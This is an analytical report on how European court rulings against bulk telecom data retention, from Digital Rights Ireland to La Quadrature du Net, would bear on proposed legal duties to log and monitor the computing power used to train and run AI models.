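# European proportionality rulings on bulk data retention and what they mean for monitoring computing power

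## What compute monitoring records and how European courts test it

Compute monitoring is any legal duty to record, report or inspect the use of computing power. "Compute" here means mainly the work of the specialised chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. Some laws already require a little of this information, and some researchers and campaigners want governments to collect much more. The EU imposed a similar duty in 2006, when it obliged telecom companies to keep records of everyone's calls and messages. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that law in 2014 and has since ruled against several similar national laws. No European court appears to have ruled on compute monitoring yet. The outcome of such a case would depend on what the records contain and on a test that the courts developed for other kinds of surveillance.

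### Why some people want computing watched

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers over weeks or months until the model performs well, and inference runs the trained model to answer requests. Both consist of enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP (floating-point operation). Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures speed. Lawyers sometimes confuse the two. For example, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the threshold in the EU's AI Act as a rate per second, but the threshold is a total of 10^25 operations.

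The case for monitoring compute is that AI's other inputs, data and algorithms, are harder to track because people can copy them at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that this makes compute unusually easy to detect, measure and withhold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, adds that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and that outsiders such as cloud companies can potentially check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Large training runs are also expensive, so a rule aimed at them applies to rich companies rather than hobbyists.

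Proposals go well beyond estimates and reports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for checks on how chips are used, to catch prohibited training.

Some of the same people also raise objections. Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, and Erben and colleagues accept that its link with capability has weakened, partly because developers now get better answers by spending more compute at inference. Small models can matter too. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Most computing is also harmless. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) compares it with nuclear material, which has far fewer innocent uses. This last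 objection matters most in a European court, because a register of all computing would consist almost entirely of entries about people and firms who pose no risk.

### From chips to FLOP

Data centres count chips and hours, while laws tend to count FLOP, so anyone comparing the two needs a rate of exchange. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives this formula for training compute:

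C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. For the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, the Commission sets H at 989 trillion FLOP per second, or 9.89×10^14. Nvidia's specification lists 1,979 trillion for 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training. That doubled figure applies only when half of the model's numbers are zeros, arranged in a pattern that lets the chip skip them. Ordinary training does not use this pattern, so the lower figure is the right one.

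Chips never run at their peak for long, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Erben and colleagues put the usual value of U for language models between 20% and 60%. The best direct evidence is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), in which Meta reports that 16,384 H100s each achieved 400 trillion useful FLOP per second, or 41% of peak. Meta's other set-ups reached 38% to 43%, and *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modelling AI infrastructure, still uses that range as a reference point.

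This report therefore assumes throughout that one H100 does about 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. The Commission's worked example assumes 50% utilisation, which would give nearly 5×10^14. That gap is acceptable because the Commission allows developers' estimates to be wrong by 30%.

A quick check suggests the figure is sound. Erben and colleagues estimate that the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train. At the assumed rate, Meta's 16,384 chips would need about 67 days, which is within the two to four months they consider normal. One H100 does about 3.5×10^19 FLOP in a day, so reaching the AI Act's threshold would take roughly 290,000 chip-days, or 3,200 chips running for three months.

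The assumption has limits. Newer chips are faster, so people count them in H100-equivalents (one unit is the capacity of one H100). Arithmetic in 8-bit format roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, and inference can run at a very different utilisation from training. These differences matter little when telling a giant training run from a small one, but they would matter when deciding whether a company is 10% over a legal limit.

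### Three levels of record

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues asked companies that rent out chips what they already know, and read their privacy policies. These providers hold customers' names, payment details, IP addresses and times of access. They know which hardware each customer booked and for how many hours, because they bill for it. They measure power use and network traffic to keep the machines running properly, and some also collect readings from inside individual machines. They do not normally inspect a customer's code or data.

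For legal purposes, it helps to sort these records by who or what they describe. A facility record gives totals for a site, a customer record describes a customer's jobs, and a user record describes a person's individual requests. The entries below are invented, with FLOP totals calculated at the rate above.

| Level | Sample entry | Does it identify a living person? |
|---|---|---|
| Facility | Site A, March: 16,000 H100s installed, in use 70% of the time, average power 18 megawatts, total 1.2×10^25 FLOP | Normally no |
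| Customer | Example Robotics GmbH, 3–13 March: 2,000 H100s for 240 hours, little internet traffic, 6.9×10^23 FLOP; booked by M. Weber from a stated IP address | The company's usage, normally no; Weber's details, yes |
| User | Account of J. Kowalska, 9 March, 23:14: stated IP address, 2,500 tokens (pieces of text) processed by a chatbot, 3.5×10^14 FLOP | Yes |

The last column matters because EU data protection law covers only personal data. Information is personal data if it relates to a living person whom someone could identify from it, alone or combined with other information they could reasonably obtain. Deleting the name is often not enough, because a customer number that the provider can match to a person is still personal data.

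Facility records are the easy case because a monthly total for a building with hundreds of tenants reveals nothing about any one of them, though a total for a site whose only tenant was a sole trader would reveal something about that person. But these records also show little about the computing itself. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation.

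Customer records mix company data with personal data. Facts about a company are not personal data as such, although companies have some privacy rights of their own. But a record also identifies the employee who made the booking, and often the company's owners, since a know-your-customer rule (a duty to verify who customers are before serving them) may require the provider to find out who ultimately controls the company. Large training runs also show up in these records. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield note that a cluster serving a chatbot needs constant internet traffic, while one used for training mostly reads data stored on site. In work they cite, software classifiers recognised AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this is accurate enough in practice, since each false alarm could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

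User records identify people almost by design, and they can reveal private details. Kowalska's log would show when she is awake and where she connects from, and if it included the text of her questions, it might also reveal an illness or a political opinion. The company running the chatbot would usually hold this log, not the data centre that hosts it.

User records are also a poor way to find large training runs. Processing one token takes about two FLOP for each of the model's active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses, according to a rule of thumb in Erben and colleagues' study. Kowalska's exchange with a model of 70 billion parameters therefore takes 3.5×10^14 FLOP, which one H100 can do in less than a second. The robotics company's job is about two billion times larger. Someone who wants user records presumably wants to catch people misusing finished models, and would have to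 justify the records for that purpose.

Each level of monitoring can use either blanket or threshold-based coverage. Blanket logging records the computation of all users, whether or not anything links them to a risk. Threshold-based monitoring applies only above a stated amount of compute or number of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at fractions of the legal limit, without opening the customer's files. The provider has to meter everyone to know who has crossed a threshold, but it already does that for billing. A law would raise a new legal question mainly if it made the provider keep more data than billing requires, keep it for longer, or pass it on.

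### Two courts and their texts

Two European courts could end up judging such a law, and they are easy to confuse.

The Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets European Union law. Its main text on fundamental rights is the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which, according to the European Parliament, has had the same legal value as the EU treaties since 1 December 2009. The Charter binds the EU's own institutions, as well as member states when they implement EU law. Most of the retention cases reached the court because a national court had paused its own proceedings to ask what EU law required. The Court of Justice can declare an EU law invalid, and national judges must set aside any national law that conflicts with EU law.

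Four articles of the Charter matter here. Article 7 protects private and family life, home and communications. Article 8 protects personal data. It requires that processing be fair, serve specified purposes, and rest on the person's consent or another legitimate basis in law, and that an independent authority supervise compliance. Article 11 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information. Article 52(1) allows limits on these rights only if they have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, are necessary, and genuinely serve either an aim of general interest that the EU recognises or the rights of other people.

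The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, is part of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. The Council's 46 member states include all the EU countries as well as Britain, Switzerland and Turkey. The court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, usually after someone has lost in the national courts. It can find that a state broke the Convention and order compensation, but it cannot strike down a law.

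Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with these only where the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for one of the aims listed in the article's second paragraph. These aims include national security, public safety, the prevention of crime, the country's economic well-being, and the protection of health and of other people's rights.

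Where a right in the EU Charter corresponds to one in the European Convention on Human Rights, the Charter gives it at least as much protection. The European Court of Human Rights tends to give states more discretion than the EU Court of Justice does, especially on national security, so it might uphold a monitoring scheme that the Court of Justice would reject.

### The proportionality test, step by step

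Both courts ask much the same questions but group them differently. Suppose a town wants to put a camera over a square where there have been robberies at night.

Courts first ask whether the measure has a basis in law. This requires a published rule that is clear enough for people to foresee how it will affect them and that limits what officials may do. An unpublished order from the mayor would fail. A rule that let the police film "where useful" and did not cover storage would also fail, because it would put no real limit on them.

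Courts next ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, such as preventing robbery. Monitoring the mayor's critics would not qualify. Governments can nearly always name an acceptable aim, so few cases are decided at this step. The aim still matters later, because a more important aim can justify a more serious intrusion.

A measure is suitable if it can help to achieve that aim, even imperfectly. The camera passes this test if it would help to solve a third of the robberies. But if the robberies happen after dark and the camera can't record in the dark, the town would struggle to show that it is suitable.

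The court then considers necessity by asking whether something less intrusive would work about as well. The town might install better street lamps, run the camera only from ten at night until four in the morning, or delete the footage after three days. If one of these would work nearly as well, the round-the-clock camera fails the test. For data retention, the Court of Justice applies a severe version of this test, which Mildebrath and González Vidal (2025) describe as strict necessity in *Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks*, a briefing for the European Parliament. The Court struck down the EU's Data Retention Directive at this step in 2014.

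The last step is fair balance, where a court can reject even the mildest measure that works if its harm outweighs its benefit. Imagine that only a camera with face recognition would stop a run of bicycle thefts, but that it would also log everyone who entered the clinic on the corner. A court could accept that the town needs the camera and still forbid it, because preventing a few bicycle thefts does not justify creating a list of patients. Mildebrath and González Vidal describe a ladder of aims in the Luxembourg rulings, with national security at the top, then serious crime, then ordinary crime. The more a measure reveals about people's lives, the higher its aim has to be. No court has had to decide where preventing an AI disaster would stand on that ladder.

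Judgments do not always take the steps in this list separately. The Strasbourg court treats the last three as one question, whether a measure is "necessary in a democratic society", and the Luxembourg court often considers necessity and balance together. The order is still useful because people often merge the complaint that a measure does not work with the complaint that it goes too far, and following the steps keeps the two separate.

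### Keeping data and seeing it

Mildebrath and González Vidal explain that requiring companies to retain data interferes with privacy, data protection and freedom of expression, and that an authority's later access to the data is a separate interference with the same rights. European courts would also see two interferences if a town's camera stored the faces of ten thousand passers-by each week and a detective later watched four minutes of the footage. Storing the footage would affect all ten thousand people, while watching it would affect perhaps a dozen.

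The courts reason that storing data can cause harm even if nobody has looked at it, because the data can leak or be put to new uses, and because people who know a record exists may behave differently. A record also creates power over the person it describes, even before anyone uses it.

Retention and access each need their own justification and safeguards, so a law that allows too much data to be collected remains unlawful even if its rules on access are strict. An authority may access retained traffic and location data only for the aim that justified keeping it, or for a more important one. The Court of Justice also requires a court or an independent body to review requests for such data.

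Several proposals for monitoring compute focus on who can access the records. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could give regulators high-level usage data on request and keep the detailed records confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings required them. That is a sensible way to control who sees the data, but a European judge would first ask why the provider had to keep the detailed records at all, for which customers, and for how long.

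### How far the telecom rulings reach

The retention rulings deal mostly with traffic and location data held by companies that carry communications. These data show who contacted whom, when, how and from where. The rulings rest partly on the ePrivacy Directive, an EU law written for the communications sector. Renting out chips is a different business, so the rulings apply to it only by analogy.

Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter apply beyond telephones, so a law within the scope of EU law that required cloud companies to keep personal data would have to pass the test in Article 52(1). The Court of Justice's specific rulings are less certain to carry over, especially its opposition to "general and indiscriminate" retention, which means keeping data on everyone without distinction. That opposition arose from what telephone and internet records reveal about a person's habits, movements and friends.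 A user record of chatbot requests reveals nearly as much, and would reveal more if it included the text. A customer record is more like a telecom company's list of subscribers, which the court treats as less sensitive. A facility total has no good counterpart in telecom law.

Advocates of compute monitoring sometimes use the analogy with telecom data retention to support their case. Heim and colleagues cite telecom retention laws, along with banking rules, as evidence that governments already use private companies as record keepers. The banking comparison may hold up, but the telecom one is awkward in Europe because the Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected those laws. Technical writing on compute monitoring mostly doesn't address this problem. For example, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, expressly excludes legal obstacles from its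 analysis.

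## Digital Rights Ireland and Tele2 Sverige: the ban on blanket retention

The EU adopted its Data Retention Directive in March 2006, after terrorist attacks in Madrid and London. It obliged every member state to make telephone and internet companies keep traffic and location data for between six months and two years. For a mobile call, companies had to record both numbers, the names and addresses of both subscribers, the start and end times, the codes identifying the handsets and SIM cards, and the cell where the call began. For internet access, they had to record when a customer logged on and off, and from which IP address. They could not keep the content of communications. Police and other authorities could ask for the data when investigating serious crime, which each state defined for itself.

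Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, brought a case in the Irish High Court in August 2006 over a mobile phone it owned. In Austria, more than 11,000 people joined a similar case. The Irish and Austrian courts asked the Court of Justice whether the Directive was valid, and on 8 April 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court ruled that it was invalid.

### Why the Directive fell

The Court first considered how much the records, taken together, reveal about private life. It called the interference particularly serious, partly because people are likely to feel constantly watched when companies keep their data, and authorities use it, without telling them.

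The Court still agreed with the governments that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the data would help, even though a careful criminal could use a channel the Directive did not cover. It also found that the Directive left the essence of the right to privacy intact, because companies did not keep the content of communications. But it held that the Directive did not meet the necessity requirement, for four reasons.

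The Directive's most important flaw was that it required no link between the people whose data companies kept and any threat. It affected "practically the entire European population", including people without even a remote connection to serious crime. It did not limit retention to a particular period, area or group of likely suspects, and it made no exception for people bound by professional secrecy.

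The rules on access were also too loose. The Directive did not specify which crimes were serious enough to justify access, did not limit how many officials could see the data, and did not require a court or independent body to approve requests beforehand.

The directive also set a six-month minimum retention period for every kind of data, regardless of its usefulness, and gave states no criteria for choosing a period between six months and two years.

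Finally, the Court found the storage rules weak. Companies could consider cost when deciding how well to protect the data. The rules did not ensure that companies would irreversibly destroy the data when the retention period ended, and companies could store it outside the EU, where independent European supervisors might not be able to check on it.

The Court did not say which of these faults would have been enough on its own to invalidate the Directive. A government hoping to keep recording everybody could conclude that it only had to involve a judge, tighten security and shorten the retention period. The Court annulled the Directive but not the national laws. *Data retention and the future of large-scale surveillance* (Mitsilegas, Guild and colleagues, 2022) describes how member states kept their old laws or passed new ones, many of which allowed the same generalised surveillance.

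### Tele2 Sverige and the opening for targeted retention

Within days of the 2014 ruling, the telecom company Tele2 stopped keeping data in Sweden, and the Swedish regulator ordered it to start again. The dispute reached the Court of Justice together with a challenge to a British retention law. Some governments argued that the ePrivacy Directive did not cover national laws for fighting crime. The Court disagreed because these laws required private companies to process personal data, which the directive regulates.

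In *Tele2 Sverige*, decided on 21 December 2016, the Court ruled that EU law forbids general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data for fighting crime. The ePrivacy Directive makes confidentiality the rule and storage the exception, and the Swedish law reversed this. The Court held that even the fight against terrorism and organised crime could not make such a law necessary.

The Court set separate conditions for access to the data, which apply to any retention law, blanket or targeted. Authorities may use the data only to fight serious crime and, as a rule, may see only suspects' data. They need independent approval first, except in an emergency. They must tell the people affected once doing so can no longer harm the investigation. The company holding the data must keep it in the EU until it destroys it.

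Under the judgment, a state may also order targeted retention as a precaution, provided it limits the types of data, the means of communication, the people and the period to what is strictly necessary. The state needs objective evidence that the data of the people chosen are likely to reveal at least an indirect link with serious crime. It may also target an area where the risk of such crime is high.

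That left police forces unsure how to choose people and places before a crime had happened. This question arose in an Irish murder case. The victim disappeared in August 2012, and the remains were found in September 2013. In 2015 a court sentenced G.D. to life imprisonment for the murder, partly on the basis of phone records that Irish law had required companies to keep for two years. He challenged that law, and Ireland's Supreme Court told the EU Court of Justice that it believed only general retention allowed the police to fight serious crime effectively.

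The Court replied in *G.D. v Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022) that targeting was broader than the Irish judges supposed. A state can target people who are under investigation, or who have convictions for serious crime and a high risk of reoffending. It can target an area because of its average rate of serious crime, without evidence that anyone is planning an offence there. It can also target airports, stations, ports and other busy or strategic places, which means keeping data on everyone who passes through with a phone. Targeted retention can still cover many innocent people, but the state needs a reason for choosing the place.

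The Court thought that crime rates were unlikely to lead to discrimination because they are not connected with any discriminatory factor. That seems optimistic, since recorded crime depends partly on where the police look for it.

Legislatures may also devise other objective criteria, so long as these do not amount to blanket retention. States can also require companies to keep records of all users' civil identity, and require shops to check and record the identity of anyone buying a prepaid SIM card. Under certain conditions, they can require general retention of IP addresses. They can order a "quick freeze", which obliges a company to preserve data it already holds, including data about a victim's contacts. A 2020 ruling allows temporary blanket retention where a state faces a serious and concrete threat to national security.

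On 20 September 2022 the Court rejected two more defences of blanket retention. Germany had cut its retention periods to ten weeks for traffic data and four weeks for location data. In *SpaceNet* the Court held that this was still general and indiscriminate, because even a few weeks of such data can give a precise picture of someone's life. *VD and SR* concerned two people accused of insider dealing in France. The financial markets regulator had obtained phone data that operators had to keep on everyone for a year. EU law on market abuse allows regulators to demand existing records, but the Court held that it does not justify making companies keep records on everyone in case a regulator wants them. This may be the telecom ruling most relevant to monitoring computing power, because the authority asking for records would probably also be a specialist regulator.

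### What states did next

Few countries have tried targeted retention, and some of those attempts are barely targeted. Belgium's 2022 law covers any judicial district with at least three serious offences a year per 1,000 inhabitants. If the threshold is low enough, such a law can cover most of the country. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, considers the Belgian and Danish laws blanket retention in disguise (Mildebrath and González Vidal, *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, European Parliament briefing, 2026). The criticism shows a weakness in *G.D.*, where the Court approved crime rates as a criterion without saying how high they had to be.

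Other states limit how long data is retained and call this targeted retention, despite *SpaceNet*. In a 2025 survey, governments avoided committing firmly to the Court's version of targeting. They preferred a "graduated" system that would vary the retention period by type of data and add strict rules on access.

National judges have been less accommodating. On 8 January 2026 the Czech Supreme Court ruled that a law requiring six months' retention of everyone's connection and location data violated EU law, as heise online's *Czech Republic* reports. The government had cited the war in Ukraine, but the court found that the retention law applied regardless of the security situation. The journalist Jan Cibulka, who brought the case, won a formal apology from the ministry responsible. Czech judges accepted that feeling watched and losing control of one's data are forms of damage in themselves.

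### Does retention work?

Little evidence exists on whether data retention helps fight crime, despite the long argument over it. A 2020 study for the European Commission found that police and prosecutors could not provide reliable figures on how many cases had depended on retained data, though some interviewees described indirect benefits. Mildebrath and González Vidal also report on a 2026 study, which they call the first academic study of retention's effect on crime. It covered 11 member states from 2000 to 2019 and found that overall crime fell significantly after countries introduced retention laws. The effect took at least a year to appear and then grew.

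That is evidence in favour of retention, but it comes from one study of 11 countries, and many of the laws came from the same directive. Other causes of falling crime are also hard to rule out. The study attributes the fall to deterrence rather than to more arrests, with people behaving differently because they believe someone may be watching. This complicates both sides' arguments. Governments defended retention mainly as a tool for solving crimes, while the Court counted the feeling of surveillance among the harms, and if the study is right, that same feeling is what reduces crime.

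The figures on timing are more reliable. When the Commission reviewed the Directive in 2011, about 90% of the data authorities requested was no more than six months old, and about 70% no more than three. That makes a two-year retention period hard to defend for ordinary cases, although police say they discover online fraud and child abuse much later.

Better statistics might not have changed the rulings. The Court already accepted in 2014 that retention was useful, but objected that usefulness could not justify recording everyone.

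Peter Charleton, an Irish Supreme Court judge writing in a personal capacity, thinks this gets the balance badly wrong. In *EU Data Nullification* (2025), he and O'Connor argue that phone companies gather these records to bill customers, and that the records then sit on servers or magnetic tape, unintelligible until a specialist processes them. They say that nobody is under surveillance merely because a company keeps proof of its charges, and that courts meanwhile lose evidence that could convict a murderer, clear an innocent suspect or help find a missing person. They also complain that the Court has made so many exceptions that no clear principle remains.

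The Court had answered part of this in *G.D.*, three years earlier. It repeated that retention is itself an interference, even if nobody reads the records. On lost evidence, it said that investigations depend on many tools and listed those that remain lawful. In 2023, a French Senate committee doubted the suggestion that the Luxembourg judges do not understand police work, noting that about 20 governments had explained their practical needs to the Court in its main retention cases.

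In the murder case, the remains were found 13 months after the disappearance. By then, a company that kept records only for billing would probably have deleted the relevant ones, so a quick freeze would have been useless. The Court says police can freeze data as soon as someone disappears, but that helps only if they suspect a crime in time. Charleton and O'Connor are therefore right that the rulings will sometimes cause evidence to be lost. But "nullification" is too strong, because evidence gathered under an unlawful retention law is not automatically inadmissible. The Court left admissibility to national judges, and the Irish courts later upheld the conviction.

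### Logging every job on every rented chip

Suppose a member state required every company that rents out AI chips to log each job run on them and keep the entry for 12 months under the customer's name. The entry would list the chips used, the start and end times, and the amount of computation.

This law is invented, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes something related, a global system that could stop dangerous training runs by cutting off the compute. Part of the system would record the identity, intentions and usage patterns of people who request large-scale cloud computing. Inspectors would also review computation logs to check compliance.

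Unlike the invented law, their plan has thresholds. The customer checks are for large-scale users, and the pause would apply to training above a set amount of compute. As examples from current proposals, they cite 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster, which is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. Some of their hardware proposals would also affect computing below these thresholds. A chip that stops working at its limit has to count its operations from the beginning, whoever is using it.

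They also identify the best argument for logging everyone. A developer could split a large run into many small ones, each below the limit, and catching this may require linking computing across time and across separate clusters. At the rate used earlier, one H100 running continuously for a year does about 1.3×10^22 FLOP, so a developer would need about 800 one-chip accounts for a year to hide a run of 10^25 FLOP. The chips would also have to exchange data, which used to require very fast connections, but Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that reduced the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold. Splitting a run this way would be cumbersome, but a government could reasonably worry about it.

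Even so, the invented law has the main fault of the 2006 Directive. It would keep records on people with no link to a dangerous training run, such as a student who rents one chip for an afternoon and could not carry one out alone. A court would also ask whether a narrower measure would catch the developer with 800 accounts. Providers could look for accounts that share a payment source or exchange unusual amounts of data, and keep longer records only on those. If that worked nearly as well, the blanket log would not be strictly necessary.

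The drafters could fix the other faults more easily. They could require a judge's approval for access, storage in the EU and destruction of the logs by a set date. They could justify a long retention period on the grounds that training takes months and a dangerous model may be discovered only later. But *G.D.* implies that if the Court treated job logs like phone records, access rules would not make the law valid, and *SpaceNet* implies that cutting retention from 12 months to ten weeks would not either.

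A compute threshold would have a better chance of being upheld. It is an objective criterion, clearly connected to the aim, and does not depend on who the customer is or where they live. It resembles the "other criteria" that *G.D.* left to legislatures, although the Court had in mind links to serious crime, and a large training run is not a crime unless the law makes it one. The SIM card example suggests that a state could also require providers to verify every customer's identity, as long as they did not have to record what each customer did.

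### Would the logs reveal private life?

The comparison with phone records can be challenged, because the Court is more lenient with less revealing data. In a 2018 case described by Mitsilegas and colleagues, it held that letting police find out who owned certain SIM cards was not a serious interference, so investigating ordinary crime could justify it. A government would argue that access to job logs is not a serious interference either.

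For facility records, which normally identify nobody, it would hardly need to argue, even if the law covered every site in the country.

Customer records are a harder case. The government could point out that most people who rent AI chips do so for a company, and that the log would cover a small part of the population. Phone records show who knows whom and where people go. An entry showing that someone used eight chips from two until five o'clock looks more like an electricity bill, because a computing job has no person at the other end and the chip doesn't move with the customer.

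But students, journalists and independent researchers rent chips too, and 12 months of entries could reveal a lot about them. If someone's jobs always stopped on Friday evening and resumed on Saturday night, anyone reading the log could guess their religion. Adding the IP address would show roughly where they were working. A burst of activity just before a newspaper published a leak might help identify the journalist who had analysed the documents. The invented law has no exception for professional secrecy.

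Much would depend on whether the log included the customer's purpose. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to trace the "intent" of large-scale users, among other things. A phone record shows that someone called a clinic but not why, while a declared purpose might show that the customer was training a model on the messages of patients with HIV. A log with that field could be more revealing than traffic data. If the log omitted purpose and excluded private individuals below some threshold, the government would have a decent argument that customer logs are a milder interference. That argument would be much weaker if the log included every individual for a year.

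How much a log reveals about individual users depends on what counts as a job. When a chatbot company rents chips, the log may record millions of people's questions as one long job under the company's name, which would reveal nothing about those people. If the law required a separate entry for each request, linked to the account that made it, the log would consist of user records that reveal details of a person's day. The government could still argue that the log did not map anyone's friendships. But people ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and the name of a specialised service can reveal the subject, just as a helpline's number can. A court would probably treat such a log much like phone records, even if it contained none of the conversations.

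## La Quadrature du Net (2020): national security, hosting companies and automated scanning

A government that could not justify a blanket log of computing as a way to fight crime would probably cite national security instead. The Court of Justice of the European Union first ruled on that argument on 6 October 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others*. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and other organisations had challenged French and Belgian laws that made telecom and internet companies keep data on all their users. The French judges who referred the case described serious and persistent threats to the country's security.

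The Court kept its ban on blanket retention for fighting crime but made an exception for national security. It also ruled on what a state may require of hosting companies and when software may scan everyone's records for signs of danger, both of which are closely related to cloud computing.

### The ranking of aims

The Court used the ladder of aims described earlier, from national security down to ordinary crime, to decide what a state may require.

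| Aim | What a state may require of telecom and internet companies |
|---|---|
| National security | Keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited time, if the state faces a serious threat |
| Serious crime and serious threats to public security | Keep traffic and location data on chosen people or places; keep the IP addresses from which all users connect, for a limited time; freeze data they already hold |
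| Ordinary crime | Keep the civil identity of all users, with no set time limit |

A more important aim also justifies everything in the rows below it. Identity data is in the bottom row because a name and address do not show whom someone contacted, when or from where.

The Court of Justice accepted that IP addresses can reveal everything a person does online, which makes keeping them a serious intrusion. It still allowed states to require providers to keep everyone's IP addresses, partly because an address may be the only lead when someone commits an offence online. A government could use the same reasoning if job logs were the only way to find a hidden training run, but it would have to explain why chip sales, electricity use and tips from employees could not reveal the run.

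Belgium's Constitutional Court had raised a different argument, that states need the data to fulfil their duty to protect children from abuse. The Court of Justice agreed that states have such duties, but held that these duties could not justify keeping data on practically the whole population without at least an indirect link between those people and the aim. A government would therefore gain little by presenting compute monitoring as part of its duty to protect life, because it would still have to show that the danger belonged in the top row.

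### Keeping everyone's data in an emergency

The Court rejects blanket retention for fighting crime mainly because most people have no connection with crime. For national security, it held that a serious enough threat can itself establish the required connection, even when nothing links a particular user to that threat. This removes the main objection to blanket retention, so only the other conditions keep it exceptional.

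The state must have solid grounds for believing that it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The retention order must last no longer than strictly necessary. The state may renew it if the threat continues, but each order needs a foreseeable end, and retention must not become systematic. A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to check that the threat exists and that the authorities respect the safeguards.

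On the same day, in *Privacy International*, the Court ruled on a British law from 1984. Ministers had used it to make telecom companies send traffic and location data in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies, which stored and searched the data themselves. The Court held that EU law forbids this even for national security. An agency that holds everyone's data can look at any person's without giving a reason, whereas an agency that must request data from the company can be refused.

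That difference would matter in designing a compute register. In a real emergency, a state might lawfully order cloud companies to keep detailed customer logs. Ordering them to send the same logs to a government database every night would conflict with *Privacy International*, where the Court offered no emergency exception. That objection would be much weaker if the companies sent only totals for each facility.

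### Annual emergencies in France and Denmark

France has used the exception without a break for years. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, held in *Données de connexion* (2021) that the existing threat to national security justified blanket retention. Parliament then gave the prime minister power to order it for up to a year at a time. The first order, published in the Journal officiel de la République française as *Décret no 2021-1363 du 20 octobre 2021*, has two short articles. The prime minister gave no reason in it beyond a "grave and present" threat.

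A second order took over in October 2022. Two individuals and the telecom companies Free and Free Mobile challenged it, and the Conseil d'État (2023) rejected their case. It held that the threat had to remain serious for the government to renew an order, but did not have to be new or worse. The evidence on terrorism was fairly specific, with eight completed attacks and ten foiled ones since 2020. The judges also accepted that there were threats from espionage connected with the war in Ukraine, extremist groups on the far right and far left, and cyberattacks on financial and industrial systems.

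The judges made their own assessment of the threat, as the Luxembourg court had asked. But they ruled on 30 June 2023, more than eight months into a twelve-month order. Challengers can ask for an urgent suspension, but without one the companies may have collected most of the data before a court decides whether the order was lawful.

Denmark follows a similar calendar. Its justice ministry, Justitsministeriet, ordered blanket registration of traffic data from 30 March 2026 to 29 March 2027 in *Bekendtgørelse om generel og udifferentieret registrering af trafikdata*, with storage until March 2028. The previous order ended on 29 March 2026, so there was no gap. Jesper Lund, who chairs the digital rights group IT-Pol, calls the threat level "semi-permanent". Lund explains in *The new Danish data retention law* that Denmark had also planned to let police use the data against serious crime, which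 would have kept most of the old system going. The law took effect on 30 March 2022. Six days later, in *G.D.*, the Court ruled out that use because fighting serious crime ranks below protecting national security.

Whether annual renewal is lawful remains disputed. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite a scholar, L. M. Landerer, who accuses France of "creatively exploiting" the exception and notes that its public prosecutor has affirmed such a threat continuously since 1994. The French government can reply that the Court expressly allowed renewal while a threat lasts, and that the terrorist threat has continued. But the judgment also supports Landerer's position, because the Court insisted that retention stay exceptional. The Court did not explain what a state should do about a permanent threat.

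Compute monitoring would make this problem worse. People who think advanced AI is dangerous usually expect the danger to grow for many years, so the emergency would have no natural end. A government could still renew its order every year, but after a decade the order would be hard to justify as exceptional.

### The ruling on hosting companies

The ePrivacy Directive covers services that consist wholly or mainly in carrying signals, so it does not apply to companies that rent out chips. But one of the French laws in *La Quadrature* also covered hosting companies, which store material for their customers, and the Court had to decide which law protected the people in the companies' records.

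French law required hosts and internet access providers to keep users' names, postal and email addresses, account names and passwords. For paid services, they also had to keep the method, reference, amount and time of payment. Other required data included identifiers for the user's equipment and for the content, and the start and end times of each connection. Companies kept all this for a year, and authorities could ask for it in civil as well as criminal cases.

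The Conseil d'État thought that the EU's directive on electronic commerce applied and did not prohibit such records in principle. The Court of Justice held instead that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies where a service does not carry signals. Article 23 of the GDPR lets governments restrict people's data rights by law for purposes such as security, provided the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The Court held that its findings on telecom data applied to Article 23 too, with the necessary adjustments. It concluded that Article 23, read with the Charter, bars national laws that require hosting companies to retain, generally and indiscriminately, personal data relating to their services.

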